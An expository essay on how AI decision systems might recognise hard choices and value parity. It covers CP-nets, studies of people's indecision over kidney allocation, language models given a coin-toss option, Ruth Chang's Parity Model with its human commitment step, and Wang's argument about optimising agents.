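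A CP-net doesn't record how large an improvement is, so no dessert, however good, would settle the choice. For some networks, testing whether one outcome ranks above another is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A program can instead list the outcomes in an order that agrees with the network, but this list also ranks pairs that the person left open.

### Tossing a coin for a kidney

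ELECTRE and CP-nets use information from a user to determine which pairs of options are unranked. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), published at the AAAI conference in 2021, investigates when people themselves decline to choose. The colleagues included the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong.

Researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They gave participants each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and told them that the patient who didn't receive the kidney would probably die within a year. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin".

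In the first study, 62 people with the coin option and 60 without it judged the same 15 pairs. In the table, the "majority patient" is the one in each pair who received more votes.

| | Coin allowed | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the majority patient | 581 | 751 |
| Votes for the other patient | 74 | 149 |
| Coin tosses | 275 | none |
| Majority share, ignoring coin tosses | 88.7% | 83.4% |
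| Majority share, splitting each toss into two half-votes | 77.3% | 83.4% |

If coin tosses meant only that people found the patients equivalent, one might expect the shares to match whether the tosses are ignored or split. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses at p < 0.01. Their test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent, but the differences are substantial.

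If the people who could toss a coin were otherwise like those who had to choose, and nobody who chose a patient would have switched if forced to choose, then about 71% of the coin tosses would have become votes for the majority patient. For one pair, 35 of the 62 people with the coin option used it and 22 chose the majority patient, while 54 of the 60 people without the option chose that patient. On the same assumptions, nearly everyone who tossed a coin over this pair would have chosen the majority patient if forced.

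McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants forced to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to toss a coin when they could. People who were torn between the two patients would probably not agree so closely when forced to choose. The participants seem to have had a preference but thought it too slight, or the reason for it too unfair, to decide who lives.

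"Flip a coin" is a poor label for a hard choice. It can attract people who don't want responsibility for the outcome, a motive McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge as possible. It also leaves no suitable answer for anyone who agrees with Chang that parity never makes a coin toss permissible.

### Five models of the same answers

The second study used 40 random pairs for each participant. After excluding people who failed attention checks, it had 132 in each group. It also dropped 26 people who had the coin option but never used it, which left 106 in that group.

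Every model gives a score to each possible answer: S₁ for choosing patient i, S₂ for choosing patient j and S₀ for tossing a coin. The probability of answer r is

exp(S_r) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

A patient's utility u is a weighted sum of the three features. The researchers fitted the weights and a threshold λ to 20 of each person's answers, then tested the model on the other 20. In the table, d is the absolute difference between u(i) and u(j), and S₂ is S₁ with the patients swapped. The last column converts the median log-likelihood into the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual answer.

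| Model | S₁ | S₀ | Undecided when | Best model for | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | u(i) − u(j) | λ | the difference is below λ | 29 people | 43% |
| Max-δ | u(i) − u(j) | 2d − λ | the difference is above λ | 11 | 41% |
| Min-U | u(i) | λ | both utilities are below λ | 8 | 41% |
| Max-U | u(i) | 2 × the lower utility − λ | both utilities are above λ | 22 | 44% |
| Dom | i's smallest lead on any feature | λ | neither patient leads by λ on every feature | 0 | 39% |

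McElfresh and colleagues say Max-U covers cases where both patients are attractive. Their formula is slightly stricter than the table's wording, because the lower utility must exceed λ by at least the difference between the two utilities.

A standard logit model, which has no threshold, was best for 5 people, with a typical probability of 41%. A small neural network was best for 30 people, but its typical probability was 32%, slightly worse than guessing, because it fitted the 20 training answers too closely. No model was best for everyone, and the differences between the five were modest.

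Dom fitted worst of the five models, and it is the only one in which indecision comes from a conflict between features. This is weak evidence against conflict as a cause of indecision, because Dom's condition for preferring a patient is so strict. One patient would be younger, drink less and have more dependants in only about 13% of the random pairs, so with λ at zero or above, Dom predicts indecision far more often than people showed it in the first study. Lowering λ below zero makes Dom a veto rule like ELECTRE's, under which a patient can win despite being slightly behind on one feature. The researchers didn't test a model that uses a range of acceptable weights, which would leave fewer pairs unranked.

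McElfresh and colleagues also fitted the models to the people who had to choose, assuming that anyone who would rather toss a coin either thinks again until she reaches a choice or picks at random. The two difference models, Min-δ and Max-δ, gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 62%, compared with 58% for the logit model. They conclude that models of indecision represent people's decisions better even when people can't express indecision. But Min-δ and Max-δ did equally well, although they make opposite assumptions about when people are undecided.

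The formulas may explain this. In both difference models, a patient's lead raises one score and lowers the other, which doubles its effect. The researchers limited the feature weights to between −1 and 1, so the doubling let these models represent firmer choices. Min-U and Max-U lack this doubling and did no better than the logit model.

### Testing the threshold with a small improvement

McElfresh and colleagues link Min-δ to Chang, describing parity as a difference too small to produce a strict preference. The small-improvement test shows this is a mistake. Suppose A and B both have a utility of 5, A+ has 5.2, and λ is 0.5. Leaving random error aside, Min-δ correctly predicts indecision between A and B and between A+ and B, but it also predicts indecision between A+ and A, although A+ is plainly better.

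Changing the threshold doesn't help. Because A and B have the same utility, any model that uses only total utilities must give the same result for A+ against A as for A+ against B. This also rules out Max-δ, Min-U and Max-U.

Min-δ can produce the right pattern if B's utility lies between those of A and A+. The improvement must then be larger than λ but no larger than 2λ, which is too narrow a range. In the hiring example, an extra 0.2 points of productivity is enough to make A+ better than A. A threshold low enough to rank A+ above A would leave A and B unranked over a range of less than 0.4 points in A's productivity. With the employer's range of weights, they stay unranked when A's productivity is between about 7.2 and 9.9.

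In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes the relevant cases as ones where each item is better in some respects and there is no obvious truth about how they compare overall. Items can differ by any amount and still fit this description, and those in her examples of parity, such as the pie and the sorbet, differ greatly in quality. Min-δ instead selects pairs whose totals are close.

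Min-δ better describes when people toss coins. Participants tossed coins over patients who differed by one drink a week, which is a choice between A+ and A. But a system that used Min-δ to detect hard choices would ask a human about that pair, and would rank two very different patients without asking if their totals were more than λ apart.

Dom avoids the problem because it keeps the features separate. Suppose the two features contribute 4 and 1 to A's utility, 1 and 4 to B's, and 4.2 and 1 to A+'s. If λ is −0.1, Dom chooses A+ over A and is undecided between B and either of them. The threshold has to be slightly negative because A+ and A are equal on the second feature. ELECTRE, Pareto methods and the employer's range of weights also pass the test, and all of these methods keep at least two numbers for each option.

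The philosopher Joshua Gert represented the value of an item by a range. Chang's article, a reply to Gert, implies that the two numbers that define a range are not always enough. She proves that, on assumptions such as the transitivity of "better", only one rule for comparing ranges allows for parity. Under this rule, an item is better than another if neither end of its range is lower than the corresponding end of the other's and the two ranges are not identical.

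Chang then tests the rule on apple, orange and pineapple juice, which she supposes are on a par for tastiness. If their ranges are 1 to 9, 2 to 8 and 3 to 7, a mixture of apple and pineapple that is better than either must have a range that starts at 3 or higher and ends at 9 or higher. The rule then makes it better than orange juice too. Chang finds it plausible that a mixture of any two juices could be better than both its ingredients without being better than the third, so she rejects ranges as a way to represent parity.

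Her objection applies to any model that gives each option two utilities and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher value on both. Adding a third utility resolves it. If apple, orange and pineapple juice have utilities of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a mixture of apple and orange with (1.1, 1.1, 0.1) is better than both its ingredients and unranked against pineapple. An engineer therefore needs a way to find out how many utilities to use in modeling a person's choices.

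### Learning several utilities from choices

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, model indecision with a choice function, which takes a set of options and returns those a person keeps. She can keep more than one. If she rejects an option, she strictly prefers at least one other, but she needn't say which.

The program assumes that she has d hidden utilities and prefers x to y if x is higher on all of them. People make mistakes, so the probability that she keeps only x from a pair is

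P(x over y) = Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y))/σ) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y))/σ),

and the probability that she keeps both is

1 − P(x over y) − P(y over x).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a lead into a probability, which is 50% for no lead and about 98% for a lead of 2σ. The program estimates the utilities using Gaussian processes, a statistical method for learning smooth unknown functions.

The employer's totals at the two ends of her range of weights can serve as hidden utilities. A+ leads A by 0.09 at one end and 0.13 at the other. With σ = 0.05, the model gives a 96% probability that she keeps only A+ from that pair, and nearly 100% that she keeps both options from either pair with B. It therefore reproduces the pattern that Bradley-Terry scores can't fit.

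Benavoli and colleagues choose d, the number of utilities, by starting with one and adding more until another no longer improves the model's estimated accuracy on choices left out of the fitting. They tested this on five datasets with three measured outputs each, such as the roughness, strength and stretch of 3D-printed parts. The program found the correct number of utilities every time and correctly predicted 88% to 93% of the remaining choices. Rival programs needed a winner for every pair, so the researchers picked one by tossing a coin or by taking the option that led on two of the three outputs. The rivals' accuracy ranged from 73% to 93%, and one did better than the new program on one dataset.

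These results show that the method can recover several utilities when they exist. But the researchers generated the choices by the same rule that the program assumes, rather than collecting them from people. Part of the advantage over coin-toss labels is unsurprising, since no program can learn to predict a fair coin. The model doesn't allow ties, so it would misclassify someone who keeps two options because they are equally good. It also treats a person who doesn't yet know what she wants like one whose values conflict.

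*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies this method to a machine that learns what a person wants. In its example, one option has hidden utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and another has 9.1 and 8.88. The person keeps both, although the second is 5.83 higher on one utility and only 0.37 lower on the other. If the hidden utilities were separate values, such as health and career, most people would probably not find that choice hard. The rule is more plausible if each utility is an acceptable way of weighing the values, as in the hiring example.

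*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) brings unranked pairs into reinforcement learning from human preferences by treating incomparability as a third answer and representing it with several utilities. Some developers already include ties in training data, but the paper notes that a standard tie model makes a tie most likely when the options are equally good. Recording "undecided" as a tie would therefore repeat the mistake in Min-δ. The paper also reports a 2022 experiment in which people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did.

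### Giving language models the option

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put the kidney questions to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Across 14 pairs of patients, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. The models seldom chose a coin toss when offered one. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin toss with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed some models' rates of indecision, but indecision remained rare.

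The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 answers from the second kidney study. The accuracy of the best, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree. None of the four had tossed a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

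Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering, and people differ in what makes them undecided. Still, the models were poor at predicting when people would toss a coin. If people toss coins in 30% of cases, as in the first kidney study, a model that decided at random when to toss a coin would be wrong in 70% of the cases where it tossed one.

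Models can also abstain too readily. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models lists of 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items ranked higher. For some pairs, the answer followed from a chain of nine comparisons. Adding the option "not enough information to decide" left Gemini's accuracy on those pairs at 100% but lowered the other three models' accuracy. These errors are failures of logic, because the lists contained enough information to answer. In the kidney questions, no list records which patients a person has left unranked, so a model has to judge that itself.

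## Chang's Parity Model

Designers must decide what a machine should do when it detects a hard choice. ANU's abstract for Chang's lecture *Artificial intelligence and value alignment* describes the current assumption that a system comparing A with B must select A, select B or choose arbitrarily between them. Chang proposes a design called the Parity Model, which has a further output, "hard choice", for options that are on a par. A machine that reached this output would stop and ask for human input. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise suggest that a ranking algorithm may need a special outcome for parity or "rough equality".

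In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make decisions for people. Social media algorithms already choose the news people read, and banks' algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage. She doubts that any government could restrict such technology to giving advice, so she looks for ways to make it safer.

The leading strategy is to keep a human "in the loop". An autonomous weapon may need a person to launch it, or may let a person abort its attack. A system that is unsure of its reward function can learn by observing people, and a designer can let people set the weights on different factors. Chang gives people a role beyond authorising, stopping or informing the machine. In her model, when two options are on a par, a person can make one of them better by committing to it.

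A project page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*, describes how this might work in recruitment. In outline:

1. People give the system criteria for evaluating candidates.
2. The system compares the candidates and decides the easy cases.
3. When it meets a hard choice, it flags the choice for the hiring committee.
4. The committee clarifies which values matter most in the situation.
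5. Its answer shapes both this decision and the way the algorithm handles later ones.

### Two mistakes in AI design

The proposal comes from a broader criticism of how engineers represent values. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang identified two mistakes.

One mistake, in Chang's view, is to assume that a machine can achieve an evaluative aim by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy in a wide range of circumstances. Hiring the best candidate is an evaluative aim because deciding who is best requires a value judgement. A CV's resemblance to those of current staff is a proxy that a program can measure without one. Matching CVs may work for a while, but it can also mark down applicants who differ demographically from current staff. Chang thinks the nature of value makes such failures inevitable in the long term, even if the early results are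 good.

Chang recommends "value-based" AI that mostly works with evaluative facts instead of proxies. It would also have to be "small AI", with each system specialised for a distinct normative problem rather than a practical task.

It is unclear how far a machine could avoid proxies. A manager's rating of someone's teamwork is an evaluation, while a count of her past group projects is a proxy, but the program receives a number in both cases. Ratings are probably better in unusual cases, where a person can notice that the normal signs are misleading. A system that uses ratings still depends on the manager's judgment, which may be mistaken or prejudiced.

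The other mistake is trichotomy. In the New Statesman (2021), Chang objected that AI treats values like lengths or weights, although no unit measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn. A missing unit does not by itself make a choice hard, as the example of the pie and the lifetime achievement showed. Her stronger complaint is that when aims conflict, designers often assign weights to the aims and adjust them until the results seem acceptable. This procedure always produces a winner or a tie.

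Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, replies that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, just as people do. But a system can weigh many considerations and still reduce each option to one number. A better reply is that systems don't have to assume trichotomy. ELECTRE leaves some pairs unranked, and a program trained in the usual way could learn to answer "on a par". In an abstract for a talk at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Chang suggests that no amount of data scrubbing, prompt engineering or human feedback can achieve alignment. This is too strong with regard to trichotomy, since suitable labels and output format would let a system learn from feedback about hard choices.

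Designers can make either mistake without the other. An employer who adds up managers' ratings with fixed weights avoids proxies but still assumes trichotomy. Running ELECTRE on CV statistics relies on proxies, though it doesn't assume trichotomy.

### When a machine may toss a coin

Chang acknowledges that some sophisticated systems already allow for uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy. She wants a separate output for parity because she thinks a coin toss is always "intrinsically" permissible in those three cases but never between options on a par. "Intrinsically" permissible means permissible because of how the options relate to each other. She puts incomparable options outside the scope of rational choice, and thinks a machine may arbitrarily make a vague concept more precise and choose accordingly.

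The claim about incomparability depends on Chang's view that only a comparison can justify a choice. Someone who rejects that view could hold that two careers are incomparable, that there are good reasons for choosing either, and that flipping a coin is still a poor way to decide.

Chang's claim about parity is easiest to defend by contrasting parity with equality. If two options are equally good, a coin toss overlooks no difference in value. Careers in philosophy and law offer very different things, and a coin toss ignores those differences, which explains why it seems the wrong way to choose a career. This explanation is less convincing for the choice between cereal and a doughnut, which Cheng reports as another of Chang's examples.

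Chang's objection to settling hard choices by coin toss is harder to defend because she also allows drifting. She thinks a person may rationally drift into law because it will please her parents. Unlike someone who tosses a coin, this person has chosen law for a reason. But if she may rationally end up with either career, it is not obvious what would be wrong with tossing a coin. Chang's best answer is probably that a coin toss treats the careers as interchangeable, which is a mistake about their value even if the resulting choice is permissible.

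The word "intrinsically" also limits what the argument requires of machines. Chang gives saving time as an example of an extrinsic reason. Her argument allows a delivery robot to toss a coin between two routes to spare its owner a phone call. Fairness might similarly justify drawing lots between two patients. The argument implies that a machine needs some reason beyond the merits of the options before it tosses a coin, but not that it must stop at every hard choice.

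### Fine's approximate differences

A program also needs a way to calculate when options are on a par. Kit Fine, a philosopher and logician at New York University, has been developing a numerical model for this, which he outlines on his page at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, *Kit Fine, Ph.D*. He works with approximate differences in value between items and gives up the idea that an item itself has a value, even an approximate one. For belief, he uses approximate ratios between credences, or degrees of belief. According to a June 2024 colloquium abstract on the institute's page *Ruth Chang, DPhil*, approximate differences and quotients let computers handle values that don't fit traditional decision theory.

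The hiring example shows why differences might help, although these figures come from the employer's range of weights, not from Fine's model. A scored 8 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, A+ scored 8.2 and 4, and B scored 5 and 8. The acceptable weights on productivity run from 0.45 to 0.65. The middle column subtracts one candidate's range of totals from the other's. The last column takes the difference between their totals at each weight and records the lowest and highest.

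| Pair | From separate ranges | From differences at each weight |
|---|---|---|
| A+ minus A | −0.71 to 0.93 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| A minus B | −0.85 to 0.55 | −0.85 to 0.55 |
| A+ minus B | −0.76 to 0.68 | −0.76 to 0.68 |

If the whole range is above zero, the first candidate is better, and if it includes values on both sides of zero, the pair is unranked. The last column therefore shows the full small-improvement pattern, while the middle column does not show that A+ is better than A.

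Using utility differences also avoids Chang's objection to representing value by ranges, which she based on an example with three fruit juices. With the utilities from the earlier example, the utility of the apple-orange mixture minus that of either apple or orange juice alone is between 0.1 and 1.1. The mixture's utility minus that of pineapple juice is between −0.9 and 1.1.

But a program can't reliably work out one approximate difference from others. Adding the range for A+ minus B to the range for B minus A gives −1.31 to 1.53 for A+ minus A, which doesn't show whether A+ is better than A. The program would have to store a range for every pair or keep the weights that generate the ranges.

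### How a commitment affects later candidates

The same candidates can illustrate what the feedback step might do, though this simple example is not Chang's algorithm.

With weights from 0.45 to 0.65, the system finds that neither A nor B is better and asks the committee. The committee commits to productivity, and the system records this by raising the lowest acceptable weight from 0.45 to 0.58. A now scores higher than B at both the lowest weight (6.32 to 6.26) and the highest (6.60 to 6.05), so A is better.

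Later, the system compares C, who scores (7, 5), with D, who scores (6, 6.2). With weight w on productivity, their totals are:

- C: 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w
- D: 6w + 6.2(1 − w) = 6.2 − 0.2w

They tie where 2.2w = 1.2, at w ≈ 0.545. This weight is inside the original range, so the choice would have been hard before the commitment. It is below the new range, so C now leads at every acceptable weight and the system can choose it without asking.

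| What the committee does about A and B | Weights afterwards | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 to 0.65 | on a par | on a par |
| Commits to productivity | 0.58 to 0.65 | A is better | C is better |
| Drifts into hiring A | 0.45 to 0.65 | on a par, though A has the job | on a par |

The committee might drift into hiring A because she can start on Monday. That choice doesn't give productivity more importance, so the system should not change the weights. A program that learns only from choices could not distinguish this case from one in which the committee did give productivity more importance, because the committee picks A over B in both. The Parity Model therefore needs information about what the committee meant as well as whom it picked.

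Narrowing the range never reopens a settled comparison, because a candidate who leads at every weight in the old range also leads at every weight in the new one. Some comparisons remain unsettled, though. Candidates with scores of (8, 3) and (6, 6) tie at a weight of 0.6, so the system would still have to ask about them.

The commitment also doesn't determine the figure of 0.58. Any lower limit above 0.571 makes A better than B and settles the choice between C and D. But a limit of 0.58 would settle a pair that ties at 0.575, while a limit of 0.572 would leave it open, so someone has to decide how far to move the limit.

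Applying the commitment to C and D is a further assumption. Cheng gives Chang's example of a person who commits to Harry and so makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. Her commitment doesn't give her a reason to prefer everyone else who has Harry's good qualities. To represent such a commitment, the system could give A a bonus and leave the weights unchanged. B's greatest lead over A is 0.85, so a bonus above 0.85 would make A better at every acceptable weight, while C and D would remain on a par. Changing the weights is more suitable for hiring, where candidates should face the same standard. In someone's personal life, it could turn one commitment into a general policy that she never adopted.

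### The project at Oxford

Chang and Nick Hawes, who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute, lead a project called "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces it as one of 20 projects to receive seed grants of up to £200,000. More than 300 groups applied. Reviewers assessed the proposals on merit and potential impact, so the award doesn't show that the idea works. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes describes the project as "taking the first steps" towards decision-support systems that can understand hard choices.

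The page from Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. Besides Chang, Hawes and Fine, the team includes the engineering researcher Luigi Bonassi, James Wilson of Dyson, Sian Gooding of DeepMind, the benchmarking specialist Oishi Deb and the engineering student Lukang Guo. The project's focuses include rule-based recruitment systems and an app the team is prototyping, based on a large language model. A user would describe a choice, and the app would assess whether it is hard, discuss the values at stake and elicit commitments that could resolve it.

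A general-purpose language model doesn't fit well with Chang's call for small AI. *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an abstract from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, mentions a different design that combines machine learning with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. The app may also struggle to recognise hard choices, since even fine-tuned language models were poor at predicting when people would toss a coin to decide who gets a kidney. Unlike those models, the app could at least ask its user questions.

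According to the abstract for ANU, progress on both symbolic and language-model versions is "already underway". Searches up to October 2026 found no published paper or result from the project, so there is no evidence yet on how reliably either version recognises hard choices.

Goodman leads a separate military project, still at an early stage, with members including Stuart Russell and Ryan Lowe, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI. The team wants to build personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior American and British commanders face in war games and operations. As long as the commander makes the commitment, this is consistent with Goodman's argument that machines can't resolve hard choices.

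### Why not predict the commitment?

A machine could save people time by predicting what they would commit to. According to Cheng, Chang replies that machines can make such predictions, but human and machine values will become misaligned unless the person actually commits.

Suppose the hiring system predicts a commitment to productivity and raises the lower limit to 0.58 without asking. Hiring A is permissible, because A and B were on a par. But the system makes an error when it treats C as better than D. On Chang's view they are still on a par, because nobody made the commitment that would have favoured C. The system can make this error even if it correctly predicts what the committee would have said.

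In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, the interviewer asked Chang why such errors matter if they affect only hard choices. Chang compared the machine to well-meaning parents who decide what career their child has, whom she marries and where she lives. These choices need not be bad, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted instead of exercising her own rational agency.

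The system could use predictions more modestly, hiring A because it predicts that the committee would favour her but leaving the weights unchanged. It would in effect drift on the committee's behalf, and the choice between C and D would remain open. This avoids the false ranking, but the committee still loses an opportunity to commit, which is serious in a decision about someone's career and trivial in one about office supplies.

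### The cost of stopping

In the same interview, Chang acknowledged that fixing AI in this way would be expensive. Part of the expense is the time people spend answering. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 and weights range from 0.45 to 0.65, about 13% of pairs of candidates are hard choices. After the commitment to productivity, the figure falls to about 4%. The rate is probably higher among finalists, because the obviously weaker candidates are gone.

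Some machines can't wait for a person to answer. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that a self-driving car would defeat its own purpose if it handed every hard choice to its driver. Its designers would need a default for these cases. Chang's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons allows one, since the danger of delay is an extrinsic reason to let the car pick. Even where waiting is safe, frequent requests may make the answers worse. A committee that the system interrupts all day will be tempted to drift, and if it does, its answers will give the system no commitment to learn from.

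Chang thinks designers should make the change whatever the effort or expense. She told Cherwell that if models could only rank options as better or worse, people would obviously change them to recognise equality, so they should do the same for parity. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because much ordinary software breaks ties arbitrarily and nobody minds when the stakes are low. Recognising parity is more useful when people would want to make the choice themselves.

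### Who may commit for an institution

Chang's usual examples of commitment involve one person choosing a career or a spouse. The members of a hiring committee may not all stand behind the same thing. If three of them favour productivity and two favour teamwork, a vote gives the company a rule that favours productivity. The two who lost may have a duty to apply it, but they haven't put themselves behind productivity. It is therefore unclear whether the company has made a commitment in Chang's sense or only adopted a policy.

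Staff also change, so next year's committee would inherit a lower limit of 0.58 from people who may have left. A person can withdraw her own commitment once she can no longer stand behind it, and an institution needs a way to do the same. The system could record who made each commitment and prompt their successors to decide whether to keep it.

Committing after seeing the candidates creates a risk of unfairness. A committee that already prefers A, perhaps because she resembles its members, can describe this preference as a commitment to productivity. Its decision then also counts against D, who was not part of the original comparison. Publishing the acceptable range of weights in advance would stop the committee from hiring someone who is clearly worse, but it could still choose a weight within that range that favours the person it likes.

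### Whether the design needs parity

A system can flag hard choices without treating parity as a basic relation of value. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, examines Joshua Gert's suggestion that comparisons of value are assessments of which preferences people ought to have. The difference between parity and equality poses no problem on this approach. To flag a hard choice, the system needs only a range of acceptable weights, whatever explains the disagreement between them.

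The feedback step depends more on why choices are hard. *Parity versus Ignorance* defends the view that they are hard because people cannot know how the options compare. If that is right, raising the lower limit means something different from what Chang intends.

| Explanation of the hard choice | What raising the lower limit to 0.58 does |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Claims knowledge that the correct weight is at least 0.58 |
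| Vagueness | Makes "better candidate" more precise |
| Incomparability | Adopts a policy for choosing between candidates whom nobody can compare |
| Parity | Records a commitment that gives productivity more importance |

Even if the choice is hard because of vagueness or incomparability, the company may still want the machine to stop. As in the dispute over Amazon's tool, people with the proper authority should set a policy or a more precise standard.

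The update is harder to justify if the range represents ignorance about the correct weight. The committee may have the authority to hire A, but that doesn't make 0.58 a better estimate of the correct weight. If the members have learned nothing about the importance of productivity, the system should record their choice and keep the old range.

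## Wang on optimising agents and hard choices

A machine can refer a hard choice to a committee only if it can recognise that the choice is hard. In *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built with current methods cannot do this, which he calls the identification problem. Even if engineers solved that problem, a second one, the resolution problem, would remain. An agent that recognised a hard choice could only pick arbitrarily, because it cannot change its own objectives. Kangyu Wang revised the paper for the 2026 FAccT conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and renamed it *AI Agents and Hard Choices*.

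Wang attributes the identification problem to these agents being optimisers. Most pursue several objectives at once, and engineers have two main ways of making them do so.

### Two ways to pursue several objectives

Wang uses the allocation of donor livers as an example, and the American rules show why that task has more than one objective. Until 2020, the United States allocated livers within regions, and patients in some regions were sicker than in others when they received one. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, a new policy that February replaced the regions with circles around donors' hospitals to even out these differences, but critics objected that it ignored population density. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while a circle of the same size around Salt Lake City covers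 mostly thinly populated country.

Suppose an agent has to choose between three policies. It has two objectives, to prevent deaths on the waiting list and to narrow the gap between regions in how ill patients are at transplant. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Deaths prevented per year | Points by which the gap narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Small circles | 70 | 2 |
| Large circles | 40 | 6 |
| Mixed circles | 35 | 5 |

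Scalarised optimisation needs an exchange rate k between the objectives. Each policy's score is then

deaths prevented + k × points.

At k = 5, small circles score 80, large ones 70 and mixed ones 60, so the agent chooses small circles. At k = 10, small circles score 90, large ones 100 and mixed ones 85, so it chooses large ones.

Pareto optimisation needs no exchange rate between objectives. The agent discards mixed circles because large circles do better on both objectives. It keeps the other two policies because each beats the other on one objective. Engineers call the remaining policies the Pareto front, and someone or something still has to choose between them.

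### Why neither method identifies a hard choice

A scalarised agent has a complete ranking once it has an exchange rate. The closest it can come to reporting a hard choice is reporting a tie, which here happens at k = 7.5. Suppose the doctors who run the programme could defend any rate between 5 and 10. If small circles prevented 71 deaths instead of 70, that would break the agent's tie but leave the doctors undecided.

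Treating a narrow lead as a sign of a hard choice would repeat the mistake in the kidney study's Min-δ model, which can yield indecision between A+ and A even though A+ is plainly better.

The Pareto front has a different weakness in that it groups hard choices with easy ones. The next table gives scores for productivity and teamwork, with any weight on productivity from 0.45 to 0.65 assumed to be acceptable.

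| Candidates | Pareto method | Totals at 0.45 | Totals at 0.65 | Verdict over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 4) and B (5, 8) | keeps both | 5.80 and 6.65 | 6.60 and 6.05 | hard choice |
| E (9, 5) and F (3, 6) | keeps both | 6.80 and 4.65 | 7.60 and 4.05 | E is better |
| Two candidates with (7, 6) | keeps both | 6.45 and 6.45 | 6.65 and 6.65 | equally good |

F stays in contention because of a one-point lead in teamwork, although E leads by six points in productivity. An employer would favour F only if they gave productivity a weight below about 0.14. If scores are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10, a Pareto method leaves half of all pairs unranked, but only about 13% of all pairs are hard choices by the employer's standard. Roughly three in four of the unranked pairs are therefore easy.

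A method that keeps the whole set of acceptable weights gives the right verdict in all three rows, and every step in it is an ordinary weighted sum. Wang's own remedy is a method of this kind. His argument is sound against a single weighted sum and against a Pareto front, but it does not show that optimisation as such rules out recognising hard choices.

### Blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability

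Wang derives three problems for AI alignment from the failure to identify hard choices. The blockage problem affects attempts to align an agent by giving it one objective for each value people care about. The case of the grieving user, to whom an assistant owes both kindness and frankness, illustrates the problem. A scalarised assistant needs an exchange rate between the two duties, which nobody can supply, and a Pareto method returns both replies. The obstruction is only partial, because the same duties still rule out a reply that is both crueller and less honest than another, and most assistants will meet many such cases.

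The untrustworthiness problem concerns how the agent's behaviour looks to people. Wang described that behaviour as alien in the 2025 version. In the liver example, for instance, small circles score 84 and large ones 82 at k = 7. If a new forecast puts the deaths that small circles prevent at 67 instead of 70, their score falls to 81 and the agent switches to large circles. Doctors who accept any rate between 5 and 10 would regard the choice as open both before and after the forecast, so to them the agent has reorganised a national transplant system over a difference that doesn't decide the choice.

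People who have to act also end up with one policy, and a new forecast might change their choice too. The doctors should worry more that the agent's output gives no sign that the other policy was just as defensible. They might have wanted to consult patients or keep the old policy to avoid disruption, but the agent gave them no reason to think there was anything to discuss.

The unreliability problem concerns learning preferences from behaviour. When Wang's traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona, a program may infer a preference the traveller never had. The error can spread to later decisions, as it would if a hiring program treated a committee's drift as a commitment, inferred a weight from it, and applied that weight to later candidates.

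### When people can help

Engineers often respond to such problems by asking a person. Wang thinks human input is not enough in many settings, such as when a self-driving car cannot wait for its driver. The timing of the question matters even when there is no hurry.

If people choose the exchange rate in advance, they settle every later hard choice with one number, before seeing any of the options. They can instead see the options first and choose from the Pareto front, but there may be many to choose from. Among 100 candidates with independent random scores, an average of about 5 are on the front when there are two criteria, and about 14 when there are three. The choices between these candidates may include only a few hard ones. Asking people only about those would be efficient, but a system can't do this unless it can identify hard choices.

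The problem is milder for software that only informs people. Chang imagines an app that shows someone choosing between law and graphic design what percentage of people like her have succeeded in each. The app doesn't need to determine whether her choice is hard, because it doesn't rank the careers. If it recommended one, it would have the same problem as an agent that acts alone.

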